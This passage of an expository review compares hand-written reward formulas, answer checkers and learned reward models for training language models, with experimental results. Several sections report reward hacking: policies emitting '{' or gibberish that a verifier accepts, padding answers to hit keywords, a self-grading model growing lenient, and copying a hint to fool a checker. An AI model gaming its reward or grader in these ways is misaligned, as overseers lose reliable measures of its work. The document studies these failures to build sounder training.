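A simulated judge built from OpenAI's language models compared the answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets. The starting model's answers averaged 100, 203 and 59 tokens.

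| Method | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers by the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward matched the learned one to within a point or two, which is well inside the noise for 500 prompts. A judge's preference for long answers can't fully explain this, because on general questions, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text than training on length did but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty contributed. Repetition and padding are unlikely under the starting model, so a policy that has to stay close to that model may lengthen its answers by adding description instead.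 The length reward would then depend on the starting model for the quality of the writing.

The reward models were also poor. On general questions, the reward model picked the answer people had preferred 61.5% of the time, while a rule of always picking the longer answer would have done so 55.7% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the gain in learned reward on general questions remained, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The share that remained was 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions.

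Better data can sometimes fix this. For the technical questions, the researchers removed preference pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then refitted the reward model. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the old policy's answers. The same change made the conversation policy worse, and the reward model refitted for the general questions was right only 52.6% of the time.

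### Length, repetition and relevance

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, found that rewarding length alone fails if training continues. Their reward was the number of words divided by 100. They used StarlingRM-34B, a large reward model, as a stand-in for true quality and checked its score every 500 steps. The score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept rising.

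Kim and Seo point out that Singhal and colleagues stopped training after at most 400 steps. But the earlier formula also has a target length, so it penalises answers that run too long, while Kim and Seo's rewards every extra word. The missing target could explain the collapse just as well as the longer training.

They then added features to the formula. For open-ended questions, such as how to make a good first impression, it became

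reward = (words / 100) × (share of three-word sequences that are unique) × (relevance to the question)

A neural search model called Contriever computes the relevance score by turning the question and the answer into vectors and comparing them. A hypothetical 200-word answer with 90% unique sequences and a relevance of 0.8 would get a reward of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. If padding it to 300 words cut the unique share to 60% and the relevance to 0.7, the reward would fall to 3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 1.26.

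GPT-4 sorted the questions into open and closed. Length is a bad guide to answer quality for closed questions, such as "How many movies are in the Fast and Furious franchise?", so the formula drops length and multiplies the unique share by the answer's similarity to a reference answer.

Over the course of training on one dataset, the rank correlation between the formula's score and StarlingRM's was −0.66 with length alone, 0.05 with repetition added, 0.86 with relevance also added, and 0.99 with the complete formula. Kim and Seo also trained policies on StarlingRM and three smaller reward models. GPT-4 judged the answers on three benchmarks. Vicuna-Bench gives a win rate against the starting model, AlpacaEval gives a win rate against an older OpenAI model, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

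| Reward | Vicuna-Bench | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 15.9 | 3.9 | 126 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 59.4 | 19.6 | 3.8 | 154 |
| OpenAssistant | 61.3 | 19.1 | 3.9 | 186 |
| UltraRM-13B | 73.8 | 28.0 | 4.2 | 213 |
| StarlingRM-34B | 79.4 | 29.1 | 4.3 | 220 |
| Length only | 67.5 | 16.9 | 3.4 | 351 |
| Length × non-repetition | 71.9 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 285 |
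| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 71.9 | 23.2 | 4.0 | 305 |
| Complete formula | 76.9 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 243 |

The complete formula beats the two weakest reward models on every benchmark. It also beats UltraRM on Vicuna-Bench and MT-Bench, but UltraRM is clearly ahead on AlpacaEval. StarlingRM, the best reward model, beats the formula on Vicuna-Bench and AlpacaEval and trails it by a tenth of a point on MT-Bench. Using GPT-4 as the judge may have favored UltraRM, which was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings.

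A second experiment started from a different model and also measured performance on 119 other language tasks, many of which need short, exact answers. The table shows some of the results.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1 | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM-34B | 44.0 | 17.3 |
| Length only | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Length × non-repetition | 41.6 | 13.1 |
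| Complete formula | 37.2 | 34.9 |

The policy trained on StarlingRM has the highest win rate by a good margin, but it lost half of the starting model's score on the other tasks. The policy trained on the complete formula lost nothing on those tasks. When the researchers assigned the open and closed labels at random, the formula-trained policy's score on them fell to 28.4, so sorting by open and closed helped preserve that score.

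The score in the last column is a version of ROUGE. A correct answer inside a long, chatty reply loses points because most of the reply's words aren't in the reference. The complete formula rewards similarity to a reference on closed questions, so this measure favors it. The drop under StarlingRM is still a problem for anyone who asks for one word and gets a paragraph, but it may overstate how much ability the model lost.

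### BLEU against an 8-billion-parameter reward model

BLEU is a formula from machine translation, published in 2002. It takes the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in an answer, works out what share of each also occurs in the reference, and combines the four shares:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and e^(1 − reference length / answer length) otherwise. If the shares are 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.08, their combined value is 0.22. If the answer has 80 words and the reference has 100, the penalty is e^−0.25, or 0.78, and the BLEU score is 0.17.

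Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, first tested BLEU as a judge on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that members of the public had voted on. With five references written by strong language models, BLEU agreed with the votes 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. BLEU did badly on mathematics, where two correct answers can share few words.

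They then trained three base models on each reward with the same algorithm, GRPO. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. As a control, one policy received random numbers as its reward, to test whether the training process alone brings out skills the model already has. Other controls used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, learning to reproduce the references word by word. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

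| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitating the references, equal number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The reward model did better than BLEU on both Qwen models, while BLEU was slightly ahead on Llama. BLEU produced 89% of the reward model's improvement on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one. The random reward did nothing for the larger model and harmed the smaller one, so BLEU's gains can't be explained by training on just any reward. The Llama results are the least informative because that model had trained on 50,000 reference answers before the comparison, and no method improved it much.

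Imitation, given as many training steps as the reinforcement learning runs, did about as well as the reward model on two of the base models and better on the third. It beat BLEU on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. Anyone who has the references can therefore get the same benefit without a reward function. Chang and colleagues note that the two kinds of training are hard to compare fairly, and the imitation run with equal steps went over the same 5,000 prompts nine times.

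The choice of prompts also helped BLEU. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, the researchers trained on the 5,000 where the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, BLEU training reached 45.3 with the lowest-scoring prompts and 40.7 with random ones. The reward model was less sensitive to prompt choice. Its results on the Qwen models hardly changed when the researchers selected prompts by its own scores instead of BLEU.

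Two of the paper's co-authors, who hadn't seen any outputs before, compared the two policies' answers to 120 prompts without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%, with ties counted in BLEU's favour. The second co-author preferred the reward-model policy's answer in the remaining 47.5% of pairs, which is more often than they preferred BLEU's if more than 5% of that person's verdicts were ties. This fits the small deficit for BLEU on the benchmark, though 120 pairs are too few to measure it precisely.

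Training on BLEU produced more factually accurate answers than training on the reward model. Chang and colleagues measured this with an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support. On history questions, the larger Qwen model scored 54.2 after BLEU training and 50.5 after training on the reward model. On long factual answers the scores were 89.0 and 87.0, and on questions about recent events they were almost equal. BLEU compares each answer with a reference that contains names and numbers to match, while the reward model scores it using only the question and the answer.

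### A stronger reward model

Overlap formulas are still in use. *EVA* (2026) trains a system to answer questions about videos and rewards its open-ended answers with the average of three ROUGE scores. *EAPO* (2026) adds ROUGE to the scores of a neural reranker and a language-model judge. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to predict what happens next in a text-based environment, and uses the same blend of BLEU and factual overlap for both reward and evaluation. Overlap is a reasonable reward there because the task is to predict one particular text, whereas a chatbot's answer has no single correct wording.

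Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They repeated the comparison with a better reward model of the same size, 8 billion parameters, that led a standard ranking in September 2025. They used 10,000 randomly chosen prompts with references written by GPT-4o mini, and added their own formula to the comparison.

This formula has a content half and a style half. For content, GPT-4o mini lists the key points of each reference and picks keywords for each point. A program then finds the longest sequence of keywords that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the longer keyword list. If the reference keywords are "fever, rest, fluids", an answer that mentions only fever and fluids scores 2/3. An answer that goes through all three words twice scores 3/6, so repetition lowers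 the score. For style, GPT-4o mini writes small programs that check features such as length and formatting.

The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| Imitating 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
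| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |

BLEU now loses by 5.0 and 5.7 points and does worse than imitation on both models. Two likely reasons are the stronger reward model and the random prompts, which had also hurt BLEU in Chang and colleagues' test. The near-tie of 2025 therefore seems to depend on favourable conditions.

The keyword formula, which is the researchers' own method, beats the reward model by about 2.5 points overall on both models. Most of its lead comes from two benchmarks that test whether a model follows explicit constraints. On the larger model, it leads by 4.6 and 5.6 points on those two, but by 0.8 and 1.4 points on two benchmarks of general answer quality and by 0.1 of a mark on MT-Bench. The result is stronger evidence that programs can train a model to meet stated requirements than that they measure the quality of prose better than a reward model does.

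Small details of the formula mattered. A simpler version counted only how many of the keywords appeared in the answer. The policy learned to write extremely long answers that were bound to include them, and the smaller model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. Taking account of order and repetition fixed this reward hacking. The reward model had a milder form of the problem, since its policy's answers kept getting longer during training.

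Formulas run faster than reward models, but they shorten training only slightly. In Chang and colleagues' timings, a fast BLEU program scored an answer about 50 times as quickly as the 8-billion-parameter reward model. But in Jiang and colleagues' training runs, each step was only about 8% slower with the reward model than with BLEU, because generating the answers takes most of the time. Formulas save more work by removing the need to collect preference labels and fit a reward model, although anyone can download the reward models used in these experiments.

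### Whether the judges favour length

Language models did most of the judging in the experiments since 2023, and a judge biased toward long answers would overrate policies trained on either a length formula or a reward model with the same bias. The clearest sign of this is in Kim and Seo's results. The policy trained on length alone won 67.5% of its comparisons on Vicuna-Bench, more than the policies trained on the two weakest reward models. Yet its answers were nearly three times as long as the starting model's and highly repetitive, and GPT-4 judged almost a quarter of their sentences irrelevant when asked to check them one by one. On MT-Bench, where the judge scores each answer separately, the same policy scored below the starting model. The size of the bias therefore depends on how the benchmark has the judge evaluate answers.

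People also tend to prefer longer answers. The longer answer won 65% of the public votes in Chang and colleagues' sample and 56% of the human comparisons on general questions in Singhal and colleagues' data. Some of this preference is reasonable, because a longer answer often covers more. A judge that ignored length completely would disagree with human voters, though copying their choices would also reproduce whatever bias they have.

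Length doesn't explain why reward models beat BLEU. One of the benchmarks in Jiang and colleagues' comparison corrects its win rates for length, and on it the reward model scored 22.4 to BLEU's 14.4 on the smaller model and 32.8 to 19.9 on the larger one, which were wider leads than on average. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen policies trained on the reward model wrote shorter answers than those trained on BLEU but used more formatting, such as headings and bold type. On the larger model, 91% of their answers contained some formatting, compared with 71% for BLEU and 48% for imitation. Judges may favor formatting too, and a correction for length wouldn't remove that bias.

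### Where the formulas get their knowledge

All of these formulas count as hand-specified, but only the length formula is written from scratch. Its one number, the target, was chosen by trying values until answers lengthened by a suitable amount.

Kim and Seo's formula uses a trained search model, GPT-4's sorting of the questions, and reference answers. The researchers also chose its features by checking whether StarlingRM's score rose during training, which amounts to fitting the formula to that model's preferences by hand. The near-ties between this formula and the reward models are therefore not purely a comparison of written and learned knowledge.

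BLEU's usefulness as a reward depends heavily on the references. In Chang and colleagues' main experiment, people had written about 45% of them and language models such as ChatGPT the rest. The researchers also trained the larger Qwen model on 1,000 prompts with references from different sources. The average score was 45.3 with the original mixture, 42.4 with references by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 34.6 with references by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training with the reward model on the same prompts gave 44.1, so changing the references made a far bigger difference than replacing BLEU with a reward model. Gemini was one of the strongest models in the test, but its answers averaged 670 tokens and the policy could write at most 512, so the brevity penalty probably distorted the reward.

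A BLEU reward effectively rewards a response for resembling a demonstration. It needs no preference labels at this stage of training, but some of the demonstrations were written by ChatGPT, which had learned from human preferences. Jiang and colleagues' formula relies even more on another model, since GPT-4o mini wrote the references, chose the keywords, and wrote and weighted the style checks. When Llama 3 70B did this work instead, the smaller policy's average fell from 31.1 to 28.9, about the same as with the reward model.

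This method needs references from a better writer than the policy. The policies in the BLEU experiments had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and much stronger models could write their references. In the summarisation experiment, the policy's summaries were already better than the references, and agreement with the reference did not indicate which of two summaries was better. Developers of the most capable models are in that position for many kinds of writing, and need a way to rank answers that are better than any example they have.

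## Answer checkers against reward models in mathematics and code

The correct answer to an equation, unlike a reference summary, stays useful for grading however capable the model becomes. Developers can therefore reward a model using a program that checks its mathematical answers against a key or runs tests on its code. Several experiments have compared these verifiers with learned rewards on the same problems.

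### How a rule-based verifier works and fails

For mathematics, a rule-based verifier finds the final answer in the model's text, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the answer key. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the model's solution on a set of tests and usually gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes.

Such a verifier can reject a right answer because it is in an unexpected form. Suppose the key to a geometry question is 90° and the model answers 0.5π, which is equal because π radians is 180°. A program that compares characters finds a mismatch, and so does one that calculates both values, because it gets 90 and 1.57. Someone has to write a rule for each kind of equivalence, such as converting degrees to radians or matching "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues,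 2026) reports that a widely used program rejected −4in when the key was −4ni.

The verifier can also accept a wrong answer, for example when a program passes every available test but fails on an input the tests don't cover.

Researchers measure the first error by recall, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the second by precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. If 50 of 100 answers are right and the verifier accepts 43 of them and one wrong answer, its recall is 43/50, or 0.86, and its precision is 43/44, or 0.98.

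Low recall harms training with GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these experiments, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a problem has eight sampled answers, of which two are right and match the key, two are right but in another form, and four are wrong. If the verifier accepts only the two that match, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely, including two right ones. If the verifier rejects all eight, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

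*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers on answers to problems in four training datasets. Precision was above 99% on all four, but recall fell to 78% on the hardest. Recall was also lower for stronger models, because they solve problems with more complicated answers. The rules therefore need more work as the policy improves.

### Judging an answer with a trained model

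The usual reward model scores each answer without an answer key. A model-based verifier is a language model that also takes the key as input and outputs whether the answer is equivalent to it. The verifier is a learned reward if developers fine-tune it on labelled verdicts. If they only prompt a general model, the model applies a rule that people wrote.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested all these methods on 750 answers to 250 problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. They counted an answer as accepted by the reward model if its score was above a threshold.

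| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 10.1% | 97.5% |
| Best rules | 68.4% | 100.0% |
| Small fine-tuned verifier | 49.5% | 89.3% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 67.7% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 78.5% |

With a low threshold, the reward model accepted far more right answers than any set of rules, but it also accepted 46% of the wrong ones. With a high threshold, it accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones than the best set of rules. The reward model had a harder task because it had to judge each answer without the answer key.

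### Checker, reward model or both

Tao and colleagues then trained policies on a rule-based checker alone, on the reward model alone, and on a combination they call HERO. In HERO, the checker sets a range and the reward model's score determines the reward within it. In one setting, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted answers between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer can never earn more than an accepted one, but the policy still gets some guidance when the checker rejects every answer in a group.

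The policies started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, after some supervised fine-tuning. Each training set had 2,000 problems. The table shows average scores on four test sets whose answers are easy to check and two whose answers are hard to check.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 48.2 | 47.1 |
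| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to check | Checker | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to check | Both | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Checker | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | Both | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Half of each | Checker | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Half of each | Both | 58.8 | 64.1 |

The checker was the better single reward when it could parse the answers. When it often misjudged the training problems, the policy trained with it scored 47.4 on the easy-to-check tests, slightly below its starting score and almost 8 points below the policy trained with the reward model. (The paper's text gives 47.4 as the score on the hard-to-check tests, but its table gives 54.2 for those.) On the hard-to-check tests, the two rewards still produced about the same score.

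The combination came first in every setting. It also won with OctoThinker, a weaker starting model, beating the better single reward by 2 to 6 points. Part of its lead on Qwen came from giving more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores varied widely. Without this weighting, the combination trained on easy problems still scored 60.8 on the easy-to-check tests, 2.5 points more than the checker alone.

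Most of the benefit came from ranking the rejected answers. Adding the reward model's scores to only the rejected answers raised the result from 62.2 to 68.4 on one of the hard-to-check test sets. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times larger made almost no difference.

A rule-based checker also scored the easy-to-check tests, which favours the policy trained on such a checker. On the other tests, GPT-4o compared answers with the answer key, so neither reward had that advantage.

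### Model-based verifiers under training

Huang and colleagues combined the methods differently, in a hybrid verifier that applies the rules first and then uses a language model to recheck only the rejected answers. With a general model of 1.5 billion parameters as the second checker, recall rose by about 3 points and precision stayed above 98%.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this hybrid verifier and, separately, with rules alone. The starting model averaged 41.0 across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 after training with rules alone and 57.3 after training with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer, but training longer with rules alone didn't close the gap.

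The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers more accurately. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. As a reward, however, it did worse than the version without fine-tuning. After about 450 rounds of training, the reward rose sharply, but the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct diverged from it and eventually fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Its best score before the collapse was 55.6, barely above the result for rules alone.

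Huang and colleagues tested how common this weakness is by giving various verifiers deliberately worthless answers to 471 problems. The table shows how often each verifier accepted them.

| Verifier | Empty symbols such as "{" | Gibberish | Reassuring opening phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
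| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

xVerify is a fine-tuned model that gives its verdict directly, while the others write out some reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suspect that this reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. In a training run with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts and the policy did at least as well on one competition benchmark as with any other verifier. So fine-tuning doesn't always make a verifier exploitable.

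The general 1.5B model is more worrying because it accepted worthless answers about a fifth of the time, yet the policy never learned to exploit this. The researchers think the policy was too weak to learn how. If they are right, a verifier that is not exploited in one training run could still be exploited by a stronger policy.

The policy can't change the verifier in any of these experiments. By contrast, in *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) let one model both follow instructions and grade its own answers. Without safeguards, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% as its grading became more lenient.

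### Equations and matrices as answers

Aggarwal and colleagues studied problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, which people can write in many equivalent ways. They collected 168 cases where math-verify, a standard rule-based program, and OpenAI's o3 model gave different verdicts on whether an answer matched the key. Human annotators agreed with o3 in 94% of them. This shows that o3's verdict is the one to trust when the two differ, but it doesn't measure overall accuracy, because the sample contained only disagreements.

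They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers on two sets of problems. The first set came mainly from competitions and has mostly numerical answers, while the answers in the second are all mathematical objects. The table shows the average score across all their benchmarks. The starting model averaged 13.3.

| Verifier | Trained on competition problems | Trained on mathematical objects |
|---|---|---|
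| Rules (math-verify) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-verifier, a small fine-tuned model | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

When answers were numerical, all three verifiers gave similar results, so rules save compute with little loss in performance. When answers were mathematical objects, using the strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the verifier nearly doubled the score achieved with rules. GPT-OSS-120B had also supplied the answer keys for these problems, by majority vote over eight attempts, which might make it better at recognising matches. But agreement with its own keys can't fully explain the better result, because the policy it trained also scored 22.7 on the 2024 AIME, a school competition with numerical answers, compared with 5.5 for the policy trained with rules.

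Training with General-verifier made the policy worse, although the verifier had agreed with the human annotators on 83% of the disputed cases. Aggarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that even slightly imperfect verifiers can ruin training. Another likely cause is that the policy learned to exploit the verifier, since Huang and colleagues found that the same verifier accepted gibberish 18% of the time.

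Another experiment compared rules with two kinds of learned reward. One was Skywork, a leading reward model that returns only a number. The other was a reasoning judge, a 32-billion-parameter language model that reasons about the answers before scoring them. To train the judge, the researchers sampled answers from the policy and used GPT-OSS-120B to label them right or wrong. The policy had only 1.7 billion parameters and averaged 35.2 across five competitions before training.

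| Reward | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, no key | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Rules, with key | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Reasoning judge, no key | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Reasoning judge, with key | 40.9 | 43.2 |

As in Tao and colleagues' results, the rules outperformed Skywork when the answers were easy to check and lost that advantage when they weren't. The judge scored higher than both, and having the answer key made almost no difference to its results. But the judge was nearly 20 times the size of the policy and could probably solve many of the problems itself. A developer training the strongest available model would have no larger judge to use. When the 1.7B policy model served as its own judge, without a key, the score after training on the hard-to-check problems was 38.8.

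### Random rewards

A rise in a model's score after training doesn't prove that the reward taught it anything. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards assigned at random. Its score on a standard mathematics benchmark rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when rewards were based on correct answers. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or nothing from random rewards. The researchers suggest that training can bring out a useful habit the model already has, in this case writing its reasoning as computer code.

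For this reason, a fair comparison should include either a policy trained on random rewards, as the BLEU experiments did, or starting models from several families. Tao and colleagues used a Llama-based model as well as a Qwen one, but none of the mathematics comparisons above reports a random-reward control. The difference in score between two rewards on the same model is still informative, because both policies start with the same behavior, but the total gain over the starting model is harder to interpret. Random rewards also can't explain why general-verifier lowered a Qwen model's score, or why scores with the best verifier and with the rules differed by 15 points.

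### Why DeepSeek chose rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model mainly with rule-based rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a reward assigned by a model "becomes more susceptible to exploitation as training progresses". The company wanted to train at large scale, which gives a policy more time to find ways to exploit its reward.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes how DeepSeek used both rules and reward models to train R1. An early version, R1-Zero, learned only from rules that checked the answer and its format. DeepSeek first trained R1 itself on reasoning with similar rules, plus one for keeping to a single language. In a later stage, it added reward models trained on preferences for helpfulness and safety, while keeping rules for reasoning problems.

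The collapse that Huang and colleagues observed supports DeepSeek's concern. The later results with xVerify and the reasoning judge show that a learned reward can also work, at least with small policies and runs of moderate length. DeepSeek said it hoped researchers would develop a robust reward model, because some tasks have no reliable rule.

### Tests as a reward for code

Most programming problems don't come with enough tests to check solutions reliably. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rewrite existing problems and generate about 20 tests for each. Many of the tests were wrong, so the researchers had a stronger coding model solve every problem and discarded the tests its solution failed. This left 87,000 problems with about 16 tests each. If a solution was faulty, this filter would remove good tests and keep any that shared the solution's mistake.

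Both rewards came from the same tests. One was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The other was a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula to about 300,000 pairs of programs. The reward model's labels were synthetic: in each pair, the preferred program passed more than 80% of the tests, and its pass rate was more than 40 percentage points higher than the other's.

The table shows average scores on standard coding benchmarks for three starting models with 7 billion parameters.

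| Starting model | Before training | Reward model | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

The first two gaps are too small to mean much. Training on tests worked clearly better for the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Training it with the reward model also lowered its scores on some harder benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, for example, its score fell from 28.7 to 25.7, while training on tests left it almost unchanged at 28.5. Zeng and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor results to possible reward hacking.

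The same reward model was more useful for choosing among finished programs. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 programs per problem and the reward model picked one, the average score was 47.7, compared with 40.9 for Llama's usual single answer. With three general reward models, the averages ranged from 37.3 to 42.5. Picking from 16 programs gives a reward model's errors much less chance to accumulate than training does. A learned reward also saves the most work here, because it needs no tests for the new problem.

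The limits of tests are more obvious in larger software tasks. An agent fixing a bug in a real project may read files, edit code and run commands for many steps, and its reward usually depends on whether a hidden test passes at the end. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that this reward depends on the quality of the tests and gives the same score to every attempt with the same outcome. A careful fix and a lucky one both earn 1, and a nearly correct fix earns the same 0 as a useless one. The paper adds a reward model that scores attempts without running the code and, as in HERO, gives more detail than a pass/fail check. It reports faster training and better results.

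### Training against a faulty checker

When a checker accepts wrong answers, reinforcement learning can make those answers more common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) demonstrated this in *VERIFIER ERRORS IN RLVR* with a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker read only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct.

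The average reward is the share of answers the checker accepts, which includes every right answer and some wrong ones. Suppose the checker at first accepts 60% of answers and half of those are wrong, so 30% of all answers are right. If acceptance later rises to 90% and four-fifths of accepted answers are wrong, the average reward has risen by half, but only 18% of all answers are right.

Moya and colleagues derived two forces that drive this change. First, accepted errors lead the policy to produce more of them, and this effect grows with their share of the accepted answers. Second, learning what distinguishes right answers from rejected ones can also make accepted errors more likely. For instance, copying the last two digits of the hint helps produce both right answers and accepted errors. This second force can also have the opposite effect and limit accepted errors.

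The outcome therefore depends on how many of the accepted answers are wrong when training starts. In a simpler simulation that started with 10% of them wrong, training raised both the reward and the share of right answers. With 30% wrong, the share of right answers rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout. The language model started especially badly because the researchers had first fine-tuned it on a mixture in which 30% of answers were errors the checker accepts. An ordinary model trained against tests with a few gaps would not necessarily deteriorate like this.

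The researchers also proved that nobody can detect wrong answers that the checker accepted from the training record alone. The record contains prompts, answers and verdicts, and it would be identical if every accepted answer were right. More logging wouldn't show whether the verdicts are correct. The proof applies to any fixed checker that returns yes or no, whether people wrote it or fitted it to data.

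Independently checking some of the answers helps. When Moya and colleagues audited every accepted answer and steered training away from the errors they found, 97.2% of final answers were correct. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers gave 95.2%. Huang and colleagues similarly used GPT-4o to judge 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and so discovered that their fine-tuned verifier was accepting gibberish.

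## Written safety rules and rubrics against preference labels

Requests for medical advice or for help with a crime have no answer key or set of tests, but people can still list what a good answer must do. Developers therefore use a reward that is partly hand-specified and partly learned. People, or sometimes a language model, write a list of requirements called a rubric. Another language model, the grader, checks an answer against each item, and a formula turns the results into a single number.

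### One refusal, item by item

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI wrote 21 yes/no statements about a chatbot's answers. If a user asks how to make a bomb, the researchers' policy is that the chatbot should briefly apologise, say it can't help, and add nothing else. One of their models instead apologised, said it did not want to give information about dangerous weapons, explained that its role was to provide safe information, and offered help with something else. The table shows how five of the statements apply to that answer.

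| Statement | Policy requires | This answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | Yes | Yes |
| States that it can't comply | Yes | Yes |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | No | Yes |
| Criticises the request or the user's morals | No | Yes |
| Contains disallowed content | No | No |

Mu and colleagues classed this as a bad, judgmental refusal. "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request" gets all five right.

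The grader answers "yes" or "no" to each statement, and the system uses the probability it gives to "yes" as a feature. It also combines these probabilities to estimate how likely the answer is to belong to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The reward is then

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on preference labels for safe requests only. In one test, the researchers set the weights by hand, with 1 for an ideal answer, −1/3 for an unacceptable refusal and −1 for disallowed content. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 1.5 to the clean refusal, 2.0 to the judgmental one and 2.5 to instructions for a bomb. If the grader is certain of each class, adding the weights gives totals of 2.5, 1.67 and 1.5, which reverses the order.

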